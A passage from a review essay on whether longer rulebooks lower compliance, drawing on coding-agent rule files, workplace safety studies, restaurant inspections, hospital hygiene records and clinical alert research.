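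Some rules will therefore never be deleted. The table compares two imaginary teams, each with a 6 per cent chance of deleting a new rule at the first commit after adding it. The chance stays at 6 per cent for one team and falls by a fifth with each commit for the other.

| Commits since the team added the rules | Rules left if the chance of deletion stays at 6% | Rules left if the chance falls by a fifth each time |
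|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% |
| 10 | 54% | 76% |
| 50 | 5% | 74% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 74% |

The first team eventually deletes almost everything. The second team's chances of deleting a rule are 6 per cent, 4.8 per cent, 3.84 per cent and so on, which add up to no more than 30 per cent however long the team continues, so at least 70 per cent of its rules must survive. Using the real data, Chakrabarti estimates that 74.5 per cent of instructions would never be deleted. If a team kept adding four instructions per commit, its file would keep growing by about three instructions per commit.

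The 74.5 per cent figure leaves out wholesale rewrites, which remove instructions without anyone judging them individually. It also combines useful rules with rules that teams may keep only because they have forgotten what the rules are for.

Chakrabarti tested four other explanations for the pattern of deletions.

| Explanation | Prediction | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Rules go out of date | Programmers delete old rules more readily than new ones | They delete new ones more readily |
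| Files move on to new concerns | Programmers delete old rules more readily than new ones | They delete new ones more readily |
| Fragile rules go early and sturdy ones remain | Deletions fit a standard statistical model of a mixture of short-lived and long-lived items | That model fits worse than a constant chance of deletion |
| Programmers have a fixed amount of time for pruning | The number of deletions stays the same as a file grows | Deletions rise by about two-thirds when a file doubles in size |

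Limited time for pruning may be part of the explanation, because deletions didn't keep pace with file size. But older instructions were still less likely to be deleted when Chakrabarti controlled for file size. Programmers also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, which could be because they remembered their own reasons better or because they were reluctant to delete a colleague's work.

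Chakrabarti acknowledges that this evidence is correlational. The commit histories record deletions but not what anyone remembered. If teams quickly remove bad rules, the remaining ones will mostly be good, and deletions will become rarer even if everyone's memory is perfect. The statistical model's poor fit is evidence against one version of this explanation but doesn't rule out every version. Chakrabarti's experiment with recorded reasons is a more direct test.

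Forgetting probably explains less in workplaces. The company with the journey form could work out why the form existed and see that tracking had made it unnecessary, but drivers were still filling it in. Amalberti's account of aviation is closer to Chakrabarti's model, because nobody there knew which rules they could safely remove.

### Why developers add rules

Developers often add a rule because a model has just done something wrong. In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 99 developers who used coding agents, and 78 per cent said they changed their rules to correct the model's errors. They typically added a new prohibition and left the existing rules unchanged. Similarly, construction firms often respond to a serious incident with a blanket requirement that also covers work where the risk doesn't exist, according to AIHS's *Construction safety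 clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026).

The projects' own records are more mixed. When Cai and colleagues classified 1,540 changes to rules, the most common reasons were to cover more of the project's context (29 per cent) and to add detail (26 per cent). Developers may find it easier to remember the changes they made after an irritating mistake.

Changing a rule does seem to improve compliance with it. Cai and colleagues checked 160 changes and found that the projects' code and other files complied with the rule 49 per cent of the time before the change and 72 per cent afterwards. A developer who adds a prohibition will therefore often see an improvement. Any loss of compliance with the other rules is harder to notice, and this comparison didn't measure it.

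Many rule files never grow. Cai and colleagues cite a study by Sun and others of .cursorrules files, which serve the same purpose in the code editor Cursor. Most of these files never changed after a developer added them to a project. Chakrabarti's growth figures come from files with more than one saved version, so they cover rulebooks that people keep working on and leave out those that people write once and never change.

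## Interviews, surveys and accident reports from workplaces

Software projects have good records of which rules people add and delete, but those records don't show what anyone thinks of the rules. In workplaces, researchers have spent decades asking workers why they break safety rules and watching them do it, but few set out to study the size of the rulebook. Their evidence on this is scattered among complaints about time, equipment and management.

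### Two pictures of rules

In *Working to rule, or working safely?*, Hale and Borys (2013) reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found two opposing views of these rules. In one, rules are fixed, comprehensive limits that management imposes on workers, and a violation is bad behaviour that management should suppress. In the other, workers are experts who make and revise rules to suit local conditions, and much of their skill lies in adapting rules to situations the rule-writers didn't foresee.

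On the first picture, a fall in compliance is a failure that calls for training and enforcement. On the second, it may mean that the newer rules fit the job badly, in which case enforcing them could make the work more dangerous.

The main argument for firm limits is that workers can't foresee every consequence of what they do. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) set out this reasoning in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, drawing partly on Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who defends firm rules. Rules show workers how much risk the organisation accepts and act as a barrier against the constant pressure to do more work and riskier work.

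Experience can even mislead people. Road workers who use pneumatic drills for years may develop vibration white finger, a painful and disabling condition. *Catching them at it* (Iszatt-White, 2007) reports that road workers, when asked about this risk, regularly answered that they had done the job for twenty years or so without any problems. A limit on daily drilling protects people whose experience suggests they are safe.

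Rules also protect workers from each other's mistakes. In *Bending The Rules*, Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues (2016) point out that someone who skips a safety step almost always assumes that everyone else will do the right thing. A maintenance crew might skip testing a system for flammable gas and come to no harm until somebody drops a steel hammer and makes a spark.

The case for adaptation starts from the gaps and mistakes in rules. Hudson and colleagues describe a valve-testing procedure that told workers to open and close the valve. The writer meant a quick check that would end with the valve open again, but people often left it closed. Hudson and colleagues also cite studies of the American nuclear industry, which found that most problems with procedures came from people who kept following incorrect ones.

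Both approaches have drawbacks, which Hale and Borys identified and Hartley, Dainty and colleagues summarise in *The fog of work*. Firm rules suit novices and the few prohibitions whose breach would be catastrophic, but they work badly for anomalies and encourage blame. Adaptation works better in messy situations, but it is hard to audit and requires experience that novices lack. A worker with an unusual problem can go wrong by sticking to the procedure or by departing from it badly, which Dekker calls a double bind. He thinks organisations should find out why practice differs from procedure and help workers learn to adapt, instead of pressing harder for compliance.

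Hartley and colleagues found that workers combined the two approaches. They held thirty interviews and focus groups in each of three industries (healthcare, construction and logistics), and an ethnographer spent 25 days among workers in each organisation. Delivery drivers used both their formal training in lifting and what they had learned from colleagues. Whether workers asked for help with a heavy object depended on how near the closest colleague was and how busy that colleague was.

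### Testing the two pictures

Mitchell's *Worker safety goes beyond human error* describes a 2021 study by Joseph Hendricks and Camille Peres of Texas A&M University. They compared characteristics of individual workers, such as experience and attitudes to compliance, with characteristics of the system, such as the safety climate and how good workers thought the procedures were. Workers' ratings of the procedures were a better predictor than their individual characteristics. Workers who rated their procedures more highly deviated from them less, used them more and had fewer incidents and near misses each year. Among the individual characteristics, the best predictor of incidents was whether a worker found procedures useful.

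The quality of procedures predicted violations better than attitudes to compliance did, which suggests that violations did not come mainly from careless or defiant people. Those attitudes still mattered, and Peres recommends using both approaches together. The result also fits a moderate version of the first picture, because a manager who believes in firm limits can still want them to be well written. The evidence is also weaker because the workers themselves judged the procedures, and someone who often departs from a procedure has a reason to call it bad.

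Hudson and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion about quality. In the 1990s they studied 182 operators and supervisors on North Sea oil and gas installations and found that four factors accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in violations. Workers were more likely to break rules if they expected to have to bend them to get the work done, felt skilled enough to manage without them, saw opportunities for shortcuts, or had to solve problems as they arose because of poor planning. Workers' opinions of the procedures were poor predictors of violations, as were good intentions, close supervision and the threat of punishment.

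The authors suggest that those opinions predicted so little partly because procedures in the North Sea were generally very good, so their quality varied too little to explain much. They add that people who routinely break a rule may stop noticing that they are breaking it. The disagreement with Hendricks and Peres is therefore smaller than it looks, since bad procedures probably matter more in places that have a lot of them.

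The figure of 64 per cent is not very surprising, because people who expect to have to bend the rules are predicting their own violations and should often be right. Their answers also don't show whether the cause is an impossible rule, a tight schedule or a large number of rules that each take a little time.

Hudson and colleagues also describe an offshore survey that sorted workers by whether they had recently broken rules and whether doing so bothered them.

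| | Uneasy about breaking rules | Not uneasy about it |
|---|---|---|
| Had not broken rules recently | 22.5% | 33.8% |
| Had broken rules recently | 14.1% | 29.6% |

The largest group had followed the rules so far but would have few qualms about breaking them. A count of violations would put this group with the most conscientious workers. They would probably break a new rule that got in the way of their work, so adding rules could raise the number of violators without changing anyone's attitude.

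### What workers complain about

In *When Good Workers Ignore the Rules*, Francescutti, Barrett and colleagues (2021) asked 205 volunteers from one large organisation in Alberta, Canada, to mark 48 statements about rules as true or false. The statements can be used to separate several complaints that people often treat as one.

| Complaint | What workers agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown rules | They sometimes come across a rule they didn't know about | 79% |
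| Unknown rules | They sometimes can't work out which rules apply | 45% |
| Unknown rules | They sometimes have trouble getting hold of the written rules | 39% |
| Excess or complexity | Some rules refer to other rules | 81% |
| Excess or complexity | They have rules for tasks they will never do | 54% |
| Excess or complexity | Some rules are so complex that they lose track | 34% |
| Unworkable rules | Conditions at work sometimes stop them following the rules | 51% |
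| Unworkable rules | They sometimes don't have time to follow all the rules | 47% |
| Unworkable rules | Some rules are impossible to follow | 44% |
| Restrictive or pointless rules | Some rules make the job less efficient | 81% |
| Restrictive or pointless rules | The rules are sometimes too restrictive | 65% |
| Restrictive or pointless rules | Some rules are only there to protect management | 56% |
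| Missing rules | They often meet situations that no specific rule covers | 67% |

The clearest sign of an oversized rulebook is that 54 per cent of respondents had rules for tasks they would never do. The 79 per cent who had come across unfamiliar rules may also have had too many to learn, but poor training or a recent revision could also explain their answer. Two-thirds often met situations that no specific rule covered, about twice as many as lost track of complex rules. A rulebook can have both problems, with many rules for other people's jobs and none for a situation the worker faces.

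None of the 48 statements was about having too many rules or about rules that conflict. Francescutti and colleagues mention conflicting rules when they interpret the organisation's high score for problems with the design of rules. But that score is an average of twenty statements about other matters, so it isn't evidence of conflict.

Many of the statements also contain the word "some" or "sometimes", which makes agreement depend on the size of the rulebook. Suppose one rule in 200 is impossible to follow. A worker with 20 rules then has about a 10 per cent chance of having at least one impossible rule, and a worker with 200 has a 63 per cent chance. The second worker is much more likely to agree that some rules are impossible, although the rules are no worse on average, so we can't tell from such answers whether a rulebook is bad or just long.

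The survey has other weaknesses. The researchers worded every statement so that "true" indicated a problem, so anyone inclined to agree with statements would have made the organisation look worse. Several companies declined to take part, some because they didn't want to uncover anything that needed correcting. 57 per cent said that workers often break the rules, but the researchers didn't check whether the people with the most complaints broke the most rules.

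More than half the workers thought some rules existed only to protect management, which gives some support to the idea that pointless rules damage the credibility of the rest. Yet only 15 per cent said they sometimes didn't know why they had to follow rules. Other pressures looked at least as important. Fifty-nine per cent said staff shortages sometimes led to rule-breaking, and 64 per cent said other workers sometimes pressured people to break rules, compared with 24 per cent who said management did.

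Australian Mining's *OHS rules have gone 'too far'* reports a poll of 600 people in mining, in which 53 per cent called the safety rules "over the top". They complained of wasted time, frustration and loss of control over their own work. Half of the managers and supervisors agreed, as did 56 per cent of other workers. The poll measured opinion, and people may resent a rule but still obey it.

The agreement between managers and workers matters because supervisors are supposed to enforce the rules. Hale and colleagues report that when rules seem unworkable, supervisors join operators in bending them, and they cite research in which managers were as likely to break rules as operators. They accept that the number of regulations is a problem but think that the style and content of rules matter more. The number is a problem partly because managers of small businesses, faced with a large and complex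 set of regulations, tend not to look them up and assume that they already comply by using their own common sense.

In this field, breaking a rule without knowing about it counts as an error, and researchers have studied such errors much less than deliberate violations. Øyvind Dahl tried to fill this gap in *Safety compliance in a highly regulated environment* (2013) by interviewing 24 contract workers in the petroleum industry about their knowledge of rules and procedures. In a thesis that includes this work, Dahl (2014) concludes that compliance depends on clear rules, how well people know and understand them, the safety climate, and leaders who stay close to the work. Hudson and colleagues expect unintended breaches to be especially common among new employees and in tasks governed by many rules.

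Similarly, Laurence (2002), in *Modelling Safe Work Behaviour*, connects many mining incidents with workers who didn't know the rules, workers who ignored them and a lack of clear instructions. A shorter rulebook might help workers who don't know the rules, but it would do little for those who ignore them because they are in a hurry. Fixing a lack of clear instructions may require an extra rule.

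### What observers see

Watching people at work avoids some of the problems of asking them about it. Iszatt-White spent time with road crews from a British company that employed over 40,000 people. She attended their safety training and meetings, ate lunch with them and rode in their vans. She gives no counts of violations. Her presence also probably changed what she saw, since the workers apologised when they swore in front of her, and on motorways a safety officer or supervisor had to accompany her.

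Most of the violations she saw were mundane. The company required electricians to work in pairs, although the previous contractor had let them work alone. A safety adviser suspected that one of each pair usually sat in the van with a newspaper while the other went up in the lifting basket. Experienced electricians thought the second person was unnecessary. They were objecting to one rule, and would presumably have objected to it even if the company had had no others.

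Other rules didn't fit the places where they applied. The company made everyone wear hard hats, including people laying tarmac on motorways, where little could fall on them. When workers had to run across three lanes of traffic carrying a road sign, the hat bounced about and could come off, and they might then run back into the road for it. The company eventually allowed local exceptions, but workers still told the story afterwards. A bad rule may therefore keep damaging a rulebook's credibility after it is withdrawn.

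Iszatt-White also describes conflicts that a reader of the rulebook might miss. Ear defenders protect a worker from the noise of a saw but make it harder to hear an approaching lorry. In one crew, a second man watched the traffic and pulled his colleague out of the way. Official advice was to dig cautiously near buried pipes and cables, because the utility companies' plans were unreliable. Crews therefore dug trial holes by hand, but where there was concrete they had to use a hydraulic breaker, which increased their exposure to vibration, and another rule limited that exposure.

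A rule that conflicts with the timetable can fail in much the same way as one that conflicts with another rule. Crews could follow the rules about both digging and vibration by stopping when they reached the daily limit and coming back the next day. But unfinished jobs cost money, and crews estimated their exposure at the end of the day so that they could finish what they had started. Managers knowingly allowed this because enforcing the limit would have meant rescheduling the work or reorganising the crews.

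The complaint that rules take up workers' attention comes closest to being about the number of rules. A site manager told Iszatt-White that his crews worried so much about whether their signs were clean and upright that they weren't concentrating on the traffic. A safety adviser went further and said that complicated management systems would ultimately kill people, because fear of discipline distracts workers from the real danger. If they are right, adding rules could make work more dangerous while compliance stays high. Some workers only appeared to comply, such as the drivers who pretended to fasten their seat belts as they passed the security checkpoint.

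For a study with colleagues, Havinga went out with six repair crews during three months at a water company and saw how they handled rules they couldn't follow. The crews often stopped work on a job, usually to hand it to another crew, and treated this as routine. Safety procedures sometimes made them consider stopping but seldom led them to do so. If one crew couldn't comply with a procedure at a particular site, the next crew probably couldn't either, so handing over the job wouldn't make it safer. In such cases, the crew's conscientiousness makes little difference, and replacing or retraining the workers wouldn't prevent the violation.

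Other studies also attribute violations to a mix of causes. *Why do they violate the procedures?* used a survey, observation and interviews on Norwegian car ferries, and attributed violations to combinations of the type of work, the content of the procedures and the way the companies managed them. *Identifying violation-provoking conditions in a healthcare setting* drew on observations and interviews with 23 consultant anaesthetists, and lists the nature of the rule, the anaesthetist and the situation as factors. According to Iszatt-White's summary, Rebecca Lawton's 1998 study of British railway shunters traced violations to workers' attitudes, their circumstances, how effective the rules were and how well workers knew them. The number of rules could contribute to any of these broad factors, but the studies' categories don't isolate its effect.

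### Rules and accidents

After an accident, investigators can often find a broken rule. Hudson and colleagues count seven human actions that led directly to the Chernobyl disaster, five of them deliberate departures from written rules. *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* explains that everything the operators did in the last half hour was consistent with their goal of creating the conditions for the test. They broke the rules to get a job done, so the accident doesn't show that the rules were too numerous or that they conflicted.

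Even when investigators find a careless attitude to rules, it can be hard to tell whether the rules were at fault. Dahl and Søberg cite Hopkins's finding that a casual attitude to safety procedures contributed to the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005. People may be casual about good procedures because they are complacent, or about bad ones because they have learned that the procedures don't work. More enforcement might help with complacency, but the company should rewrite procedures that don't work.

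Francescutti and colleagues found that the Alberta government's published investigations of fatal accidents described the sequence of events in detail but included almost no analysis of why people had acted as they did. They contrast this with aviation, where investigators routinely examine procedures, workload, fatigue and the organisation's safety culture. A report that ends by recommending better hazard identification doesn't explain why workers missed the hazard.

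Mascini (2005), who studied why staff at a coke factory broke safety rules, writes in *The Blameworthiness of Health and Safety Rule Violations* that disasters usually lead to tighter regulation. Mascini points out that this response assumes the rules were good and the people who broke them were wrong. Companies likewise tend to add checks to a procedure after an incident. But according to Hudson and colleagues, many problems with procedures arise because people don't have time for every step or think some checks are redundant. An investigation that blames a violation on the worker may therefore create the conditions for another one.

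Accidents in which everyone followed the rules are easy to overlook. A site manager told Iszatt-White about a crew that had closed a motorway lane as the regulations required. A driver had a heart attack, went through the cones and killed two people. An investigator looking for broken rules would have found that the crew broke none, although the rules had failed to protect them.

Investigators also seldom know how often people broke the same rules without an accident. Aviation is an exception, because observers began riding along on ordinary airline flights in 1996 and had watched nearly 20,000 by the mid-2000s. According to Francescutti and colleagues, crews deliberately departed from procedure on nearly half of those flights. Analysts believe that such departures contributed to 40 per cent of accidents. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a crew can depart from procedure on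 a flight that crashes for some other reason. Still, if investigators found a departure in half of all crashes, that would not distinguish those flights from ordinary ones.

Other comparisons suggest that violations are dangerous all the same. Francescutti and colleagues cite research in which airline crews who deliberately broke procedures were two to three times as likely to make unintended errors. This could be because violations lead to errors or because difficult flights lead to both. Hudson and colleagues describe a survey of 1,656 drivers in which those who reported more violations were more likely to have been in accidents, even after the researchers allowed for age, gender and exposure to traffic. Reported errors and lapses didn't predict accidents.

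To blame an accident on the length of a rulebook, investigators would need to compare workplaces that do similar work with different numbers of rules. Interviews with survivors can't provide that comparison. Workers at a refinery that has exploded may sincerely say that nobody could have followed so many procedures, but workers at other refineries with equally thick manuals might say the same, and investigators have no reason to interview them if there hasn't been an accident.

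## Inspection and hospital records

Health inspectors and hospital researchers have counted how often people follow particular rules, and some have compared compliance under lighter and heavier demands. If longer rulebooks lower compliance, we might expect compliance to keep falling as demands increase (a dose-response relation). But heavier demands can mean more rules, more complicated rules, more occasions to follow the same rule, or sicker patients.

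### Restaurant inspections

Vanderbilt University's *Why some rules are meant to be broken* (2019) describes a study of whether features of rules make organisations more likely to break them. David Lehman, Bruce Cooil and Rangaraj Ramanujam analysed 1,011 health inspections of 289 restaurants in Santa Monica, California, between 2007 and 2010. Inspectors arrived unannounced about every four months and marked each applicable food safety rule as followed or broken, whether or not the breach was deliberate, which produced 81,266 observations. Restaurants broke an average of 4.8 of the 86 rules per inspection.

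Lehman and colleagues measured a rule's complexity by counting its parts (the sections of state food law it covered) and its links (the other rules whose breach could cause a breach of this one). For example, the rule about clean food-contact surfaces had four parts and five links, and inspectors found restaurants breaking it 12.9 per cent of the time.

| Difference between rules | Change in the chance of a breach, if the restaurant followed the rule at the last inspection | Change if it broke the rule at the last inspection |
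|---|---|---|
| Three parts instead of one | +1.2 points | −0.6 points (possibly chance) |
| One link instead of none | +2.2 points | +1.5 points |
| Both | +3.4 points | +0.9 points (possibly chance) |

The 3.4-point difference is a relative increase of 78 per cent, from a breach rate of about 4.3 per cent to 7.7 per cent. The comparison adjusted for differences between restaurants and inspectors and for the penalty attached to each rule. Lehman and colleagues suggest that complex rules take more attention to follow, and that links between rules make breaches harder to correct because staff may change the wrong routine when the cause is a breach of another rule. They didn't observe kitchen staff at work, so they couldn't test either explanation.

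Accumulation could explain the result for parts, because an inspector marks the whole rule as broken if a restaurant fails any part of it. If all parts were equally easy to break and failures were independent, restaurants would break a three-part rule almost three times as often as a one-part rule. The actual difference was far smaller, so there is no sign that extra parts made each part harder to follow. The result for links also follows partly from how links are defined, because the inspection guide lists a link only where breaking one rule can lead to breaking another.

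The study can't show what happens when a rulebook grows, because every restaurant was subject to the same 86 rules throughout. *Formalization and Consistency Heighten Organizational Rule Following* (Borry et al., 2018) doesn't show this either, because its experiment and survey tested the attributes of rules, not how many there were.

One weakness of inspection records is that firms may comply only when they think an inspection is likely (Makofske 2020, *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*). The layout of the inspector's form seems to matter less. *Do Checklists Make a Difference* used 95,087 inspections to compare how 37 inspectors scored the same 15 violations before and after a switch to a checklist, and found no appreciable effect.

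### Handwashing in busy wards

Hospital staff are supposed to clean their hands at set moments, such as before and after touching a patient. *Compliance with handwashing in a teaching hospital* (Pittet, Mourouga and Perneger, 1999) measured how often staff in Geneva did so. According to *Doctor, Wash Your Hands!*, a commentary on the study, infection-control nurses watched staff on 48 wards in 20-minute periods over 14 days. Staff washed their hands on 48 per cent of the 2,834 occasions that called for it.

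Staff were less likely to comply when occasions that called for compliance came more often. The last column of the table converts the odds into compliance rates, assuming that staff complied 55 per cent of the time when they were least busy.

| Occasions per hour of care | Odds of not washing, relative to the first row | 95% confidence interval | Illustrative compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 1 | – | 55% |
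| 21–40 | 1.3 | 1.0–1.7 | 48% |
| 41–60 | 2.1 | 1.5–2.9 | 37% |
| More than 60 | 2.1 | 1.3–3.5 | 37% |

This is a dose-response relation, although it levels off at the top. Pittet and colleagues adjusted for other differences, including the type of ward, the staff member's profession and whether the procedure carried a high risk of contamination. But the dose was the number of times staff had to follow one rule, so the result doesn't show how the number of rules affects compliance.

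Lack of time is the obvious explanation. Relias Media's *Hand Hygiene in Hospitals* notes that washing takes 8 to 10 seconds, but that walking to the sink, washing and returning to the patient might take a minute. At 60 occasions an hour, full compliance would leave no time for the patient. Staff did wash more often as occasions increased, but not enough to keep up. On the illustrative figures, they would wash 11 times an hour when there were 20 occasions and about 18 times when there were 50.

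A later study, *Alcohol-based handrub improves compliance with hand hygiene in intensive care units* (2002), tested the time explanation through a campaign that gave staff individual bottles of handrub, which is quicker to use than soap and water. Compliance by handwashing again fell, by an average of 4.7 per cent for every 10 extra occasions an hour, but compliance by handrubbing didn't. Overall compliance rose from 38.4 to 54.5 per cent during the study. Handrub probably didn't completely stop compliance from falling as occasions increased, since staff still washed with soap on about 30 per cent of occasions and did so less when they were busy.

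*Effectiveness of a hospital-wide programme to improve compliance with hand hygiene* reports that compliance across the Geneva hospital rose from 48 per cent in 1994 to 66 per cent in 1997. The campaign also included posters and feedback on performance, so the handrub may not account for all of the rise. As far as the published results show, the hospital did not shorten its rulebook during that time.

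Time pressure can also affect how often people follow a set of rules. In 2009, observers at eleven teaching hospitals watched staff enter and leave the rooms of patients in isolation. Staff had to clean their hands, put on a gown, put on gloves, take both off on leaving and clean their hands again. They followed all five rules 31.5 per cent of the time where at most a fifth of patients were in isolation, and 6.5 per cent of the time where more than three-fifths were. The number of rules per patient was the same, but staff had to go through the routine for more patients. After adjustment for other factors, the estimated effect was very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 37 times the odds of non-compliance.

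Compliance with the isolation rules was also strongly clustered. Rates for the five individual rules ranged from 37 to 80 per cent. If compliance with each rule were independent, about 11 per cent would have complied with all five, but the observed figure was 29 per cent. Some staff, or some wards, probably followed the whole routine while others skipped most of it.

### Withdrawing and adding a glove rule

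Two studies measured compliance with one rule while a hospital changed another, which bears more directly on our question. Until 2011, the University Hospital of Bern required staff to wear gloves for all care of patients on contact precautions, mostly people carrying drug-resistant bacteria. It then dropped this requirement, against international guidelines, and required gloves only in situations such as contact with body fluids. *Improved hand hygiene compliance after eliminating mandatory glove use from contact precautions* (Cusini, Nydegger and colleagues, 2015) compared hand hygiene before and after the change.

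| Hand hygiene compliance | 2009, gloves mandatory | 2012, rule withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on contact precautions, all occasions | 52% | 85% |
| – before touching the patient | 32% | 77% |
| – before a sterile procedure | 24% | 72% |
| – after touching the patient | 94% | 94% |
| Other patients, all occasions | 63% | 81% |

Hand-cleaning compliance rose by about 15 percentage points more for patients on contact precautions than for other patients. The glove rule had interfered with the hand-cleaning rule because staff tended to put gloves on at the door and keep them on until they left. Cleaning their hands in between would have meant changing gloves. Compliance improved at the moments when gloves were an obstacle, but not after patient contact, when it was already high. This suggests that the two rules conflicted, and that withdrawing an unrelated rule would probably not have had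 the same effect.

The comparison wasn't randomised, and staff knew they were being observed. Cusini and colleagues add that hand hygiene had been improving across the hospital for years, and that compliance is easier to raise from a low starting point. They may therefore have overestimated the benefit of withdrawing the rule.

In a randomised trial, researchers assigned 20 intensive care units in different US hospitals either to carry on as usual or to add a rule requiring gloves and gowns for all patient contact, according to *The Impact of Universal Glove and Gown Use on Clostridioides Difficile Acquisition*, a later analysis of the trial. *Universal glove and gown use and acquisition of antibiotic-resistant bacteria* reports that staff cleaned their hands on leaving a room 78.3 per cent of the time under the extra rule, compared with 62.9 per cent under the usual rules. This is evidence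 against the idea that any extra rule lowers compliance with the others.

One possible reason is that staff avoided some of the extra work by entering rooms less often. *Universal glove and gown use* reports 4.28 room entries an hour under the new rule and 5.24 without it, so staff had fewer occasions to clean their hands. Gloves may also remind people that a patient could be infectious. The trial measured hand hygiene on leaving the room, so it doesn't contradict the Bern results. In Bern, too, staff were more likely to clean their hands after touching a patient when gloves were mandatory (94 per cent) than when they weren't (75 per cent).

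Withdrawing a rule can also raise measured compliance without changing what anyone does. Infection Control Today (2023) describes a trial, led by Kerri Thom, of a policy that let staff put on non-sterile gloves without cleaning their hands first. Before the change, staff followed the hand-cleaning rule 35 per cent of the time. The main outcome was adherence to the expected practice, so a nurse who had always skipped hand cleaning would count as non-compliant before the change and compliant afterwards.

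### Reminders to doctors

When a doctor opens a patient's file, electronic health records show reminders about guidelines, for example that the patient is due for a vaccine or a cancer screening. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 1.27 million of these reminders in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. The reminders went to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York City between 2010 and 2013. A clinician accepted a reminder by clicking "accept" or opening the set of orders it suggested.

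Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 15.8 per cent of them, compared with 26.7 per cent for those who received fewer. After adjustment for other factors, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30 per cent lower acceptance rate. The table applies that figure to a hypothetical clinician who accepts a quarter of reminders when there are two per visit.

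| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Number accepted per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 17.5% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 12.3% | 0.49 |
| 5 | 8.6% | 0.43 |

The share of reminders accepted falls by about half between two reminders and four, but the number accepted hardly changes. We would expect this if a clinician has time to act on about one reminder every two visits, however many appear. This pattern fits the idea of a compliance budget more closely than the handwashing results do.

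Ancker and colleagues tried to separate the number of reminders from other burdens. Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits a year were no less likely to accept reminders. About a quarter of reminders were repeats for the same patient and clinician within a year, and acceptance was 10 per cent lower for every five-point increase in the share of repeats. Clinicians with sicker patients also accepted fewer reminders, though after adjustment this difference could have been due to chance. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders showed no general decline over time, so clinicians did not accept reminders less often simply because they had become familiar.

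The main weakness is that the analysis compared clinicians' averages, so it doesn't show that the same doctor accepts fewer reminders in a visit with five than in a visit with two. Causation could also run the other way, because a reminder that a clinician ignores may well reappear at the next visit. Adjusting for repeats within a year should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all. Ignoring a reminder also isn't always a breach, since the patient may already have had the vaccine elsewhere.

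Some results conflict with the idea that alert volume is the problem. In the same data, clinicians who received more drug safety alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect that this reflects an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many drugs they take, but such a difference could also explain the result for reminders. They also cite a systematic review and a later study that found no relation between the number of alerts and the share clinicians overrode.

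Other research supports an effect of volume, though much of it is weak. Ancker and colleagues describe a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 per cent after it retired irrelevant alerts. In a trial of public health messages, each additional message per week reduced the odds of recalling a message's content by 41 per cent, but the trial did not measure compliance. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study, based partly on nurses' own reports, in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than those who received fewer than 10.

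Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* complained about irrelevant alerts, badly timed alerts and information overload. Some said useless alerts tired them less because they had stopped relying on them.

### Guidelines that don't fit into a day

In *Revisiting the Time Needed to Provide Adult Primary Care*, Porter, Boyd and colleagues (2022) estimated how long an American primary care doctor would need to follow the guidelines for 2,500 typical adult patients. They used national health survey data to create 1,000 lists of hypothetical patients, worked out which guidelines applied to each patient, and added up the time.

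| Work | Hours a day, doctor alone | Hours a day, with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 14.1 | 2.0 |
| Ten common chronic diseases | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Acute care | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Records and messages | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Total | 26.7 | 9.3 |

The total is higher than the 21.7 hours in *Family Physicians as Team Leaders*, but this doesn't show that the rulebook grew. The estimate for prevention alone was nearly twice the 7.4 hours cited in *Estimated time spent on preventive services by primary care physicians*. Porter and colleagues attribute most of that difference to how they calculated time for counselling, which research had shown takes many sessions to work.

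The time required varies widely between guidelines. Of the 48 preventive tasks that Porter and colleagues list, counselling patients about obesity would take 4.1 hours a day, while some others would average less than a second. Deleting the 22 shortest tasks would save less than a quarter of an hour a day, far less than deleting obesity counselling alone. The number of guidelines is therefore a poor measure of the burden they impose.

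Porter and colleagues simulated these hours and had to assume some of the inputs, such as 10 minutes per visit for each chronic disease. Their conclusion still holds under different assumptions. A doctor working alone with only 1,500 patients would need 16 hours, but in the most favourable scenario, with a small patient list, short visits and a lot of help from colleagues, the total fell to 4.5 hours.

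Porter and colleagues didn't measure what doctors do, but they infer that many must be omitting services, cutting them short or working overtime. *Assessment of Physician Priorities in Delivery of Preventive Care* reports that only 8 per cent of US adults receive every preventive service recommended for them. Lack of time can't be the whole reason, since patients also decline or miss appointments. The figure is also low because it excludes anyone who misses even one service. If ten services applied to each person and failures were independent, 8 per cent of people would receive all ten even if each service reached 78 per cent of those who needed it.

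### Is there a dose-response relation?

Compliance did fall as demands rose in several of these records, but the number of rules was seldom what varied.

| What changed | Compliance | What happened to the number of rules |
|---|---|---|
| A food safety rule had more parts or links | Lower | Stayed at 86 |
| One handwashing rule applied more often | Lower, then level | Stayed the same |
| More patients needed isolation precautions | Lower | Stayed the same |
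| Clinicians received more reminders per visit | Lower | More guidelines probably applied, but patients' needs also differed |
| A hospital withdrew a glove rule | Higher for hand hygiene | Fell by one |
| Trial units gained a glove and gown rule | Higher for hand hygiene on leaving | Rose by one |

The evidence for a dose-response relation is therefore good for workload and suggestive for reminders, but there is almost no evidence for the number of rules itself. The reminder study comes closest, because different reminders usually stand for different guidelines, but nobody assigned clinicians to receive more or fewer of them. Only one randomised comparison here added a requirement and reported compliance with another rule. It found that compliance improved, but adding a single rule can't show how compliance changes between ten rules and a hundred.

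None of these studies randomly assigned people to rulebooks of several different lengths. A hospital could randomly assign similar wards checklists of 5, 10 or 20 items, all including the same five, and measure compliance with those five. It would also need to record how long the added items took, since twenty quick checks might take staff less time than one trip to the sink.

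## Experiments that vary the number of instructions

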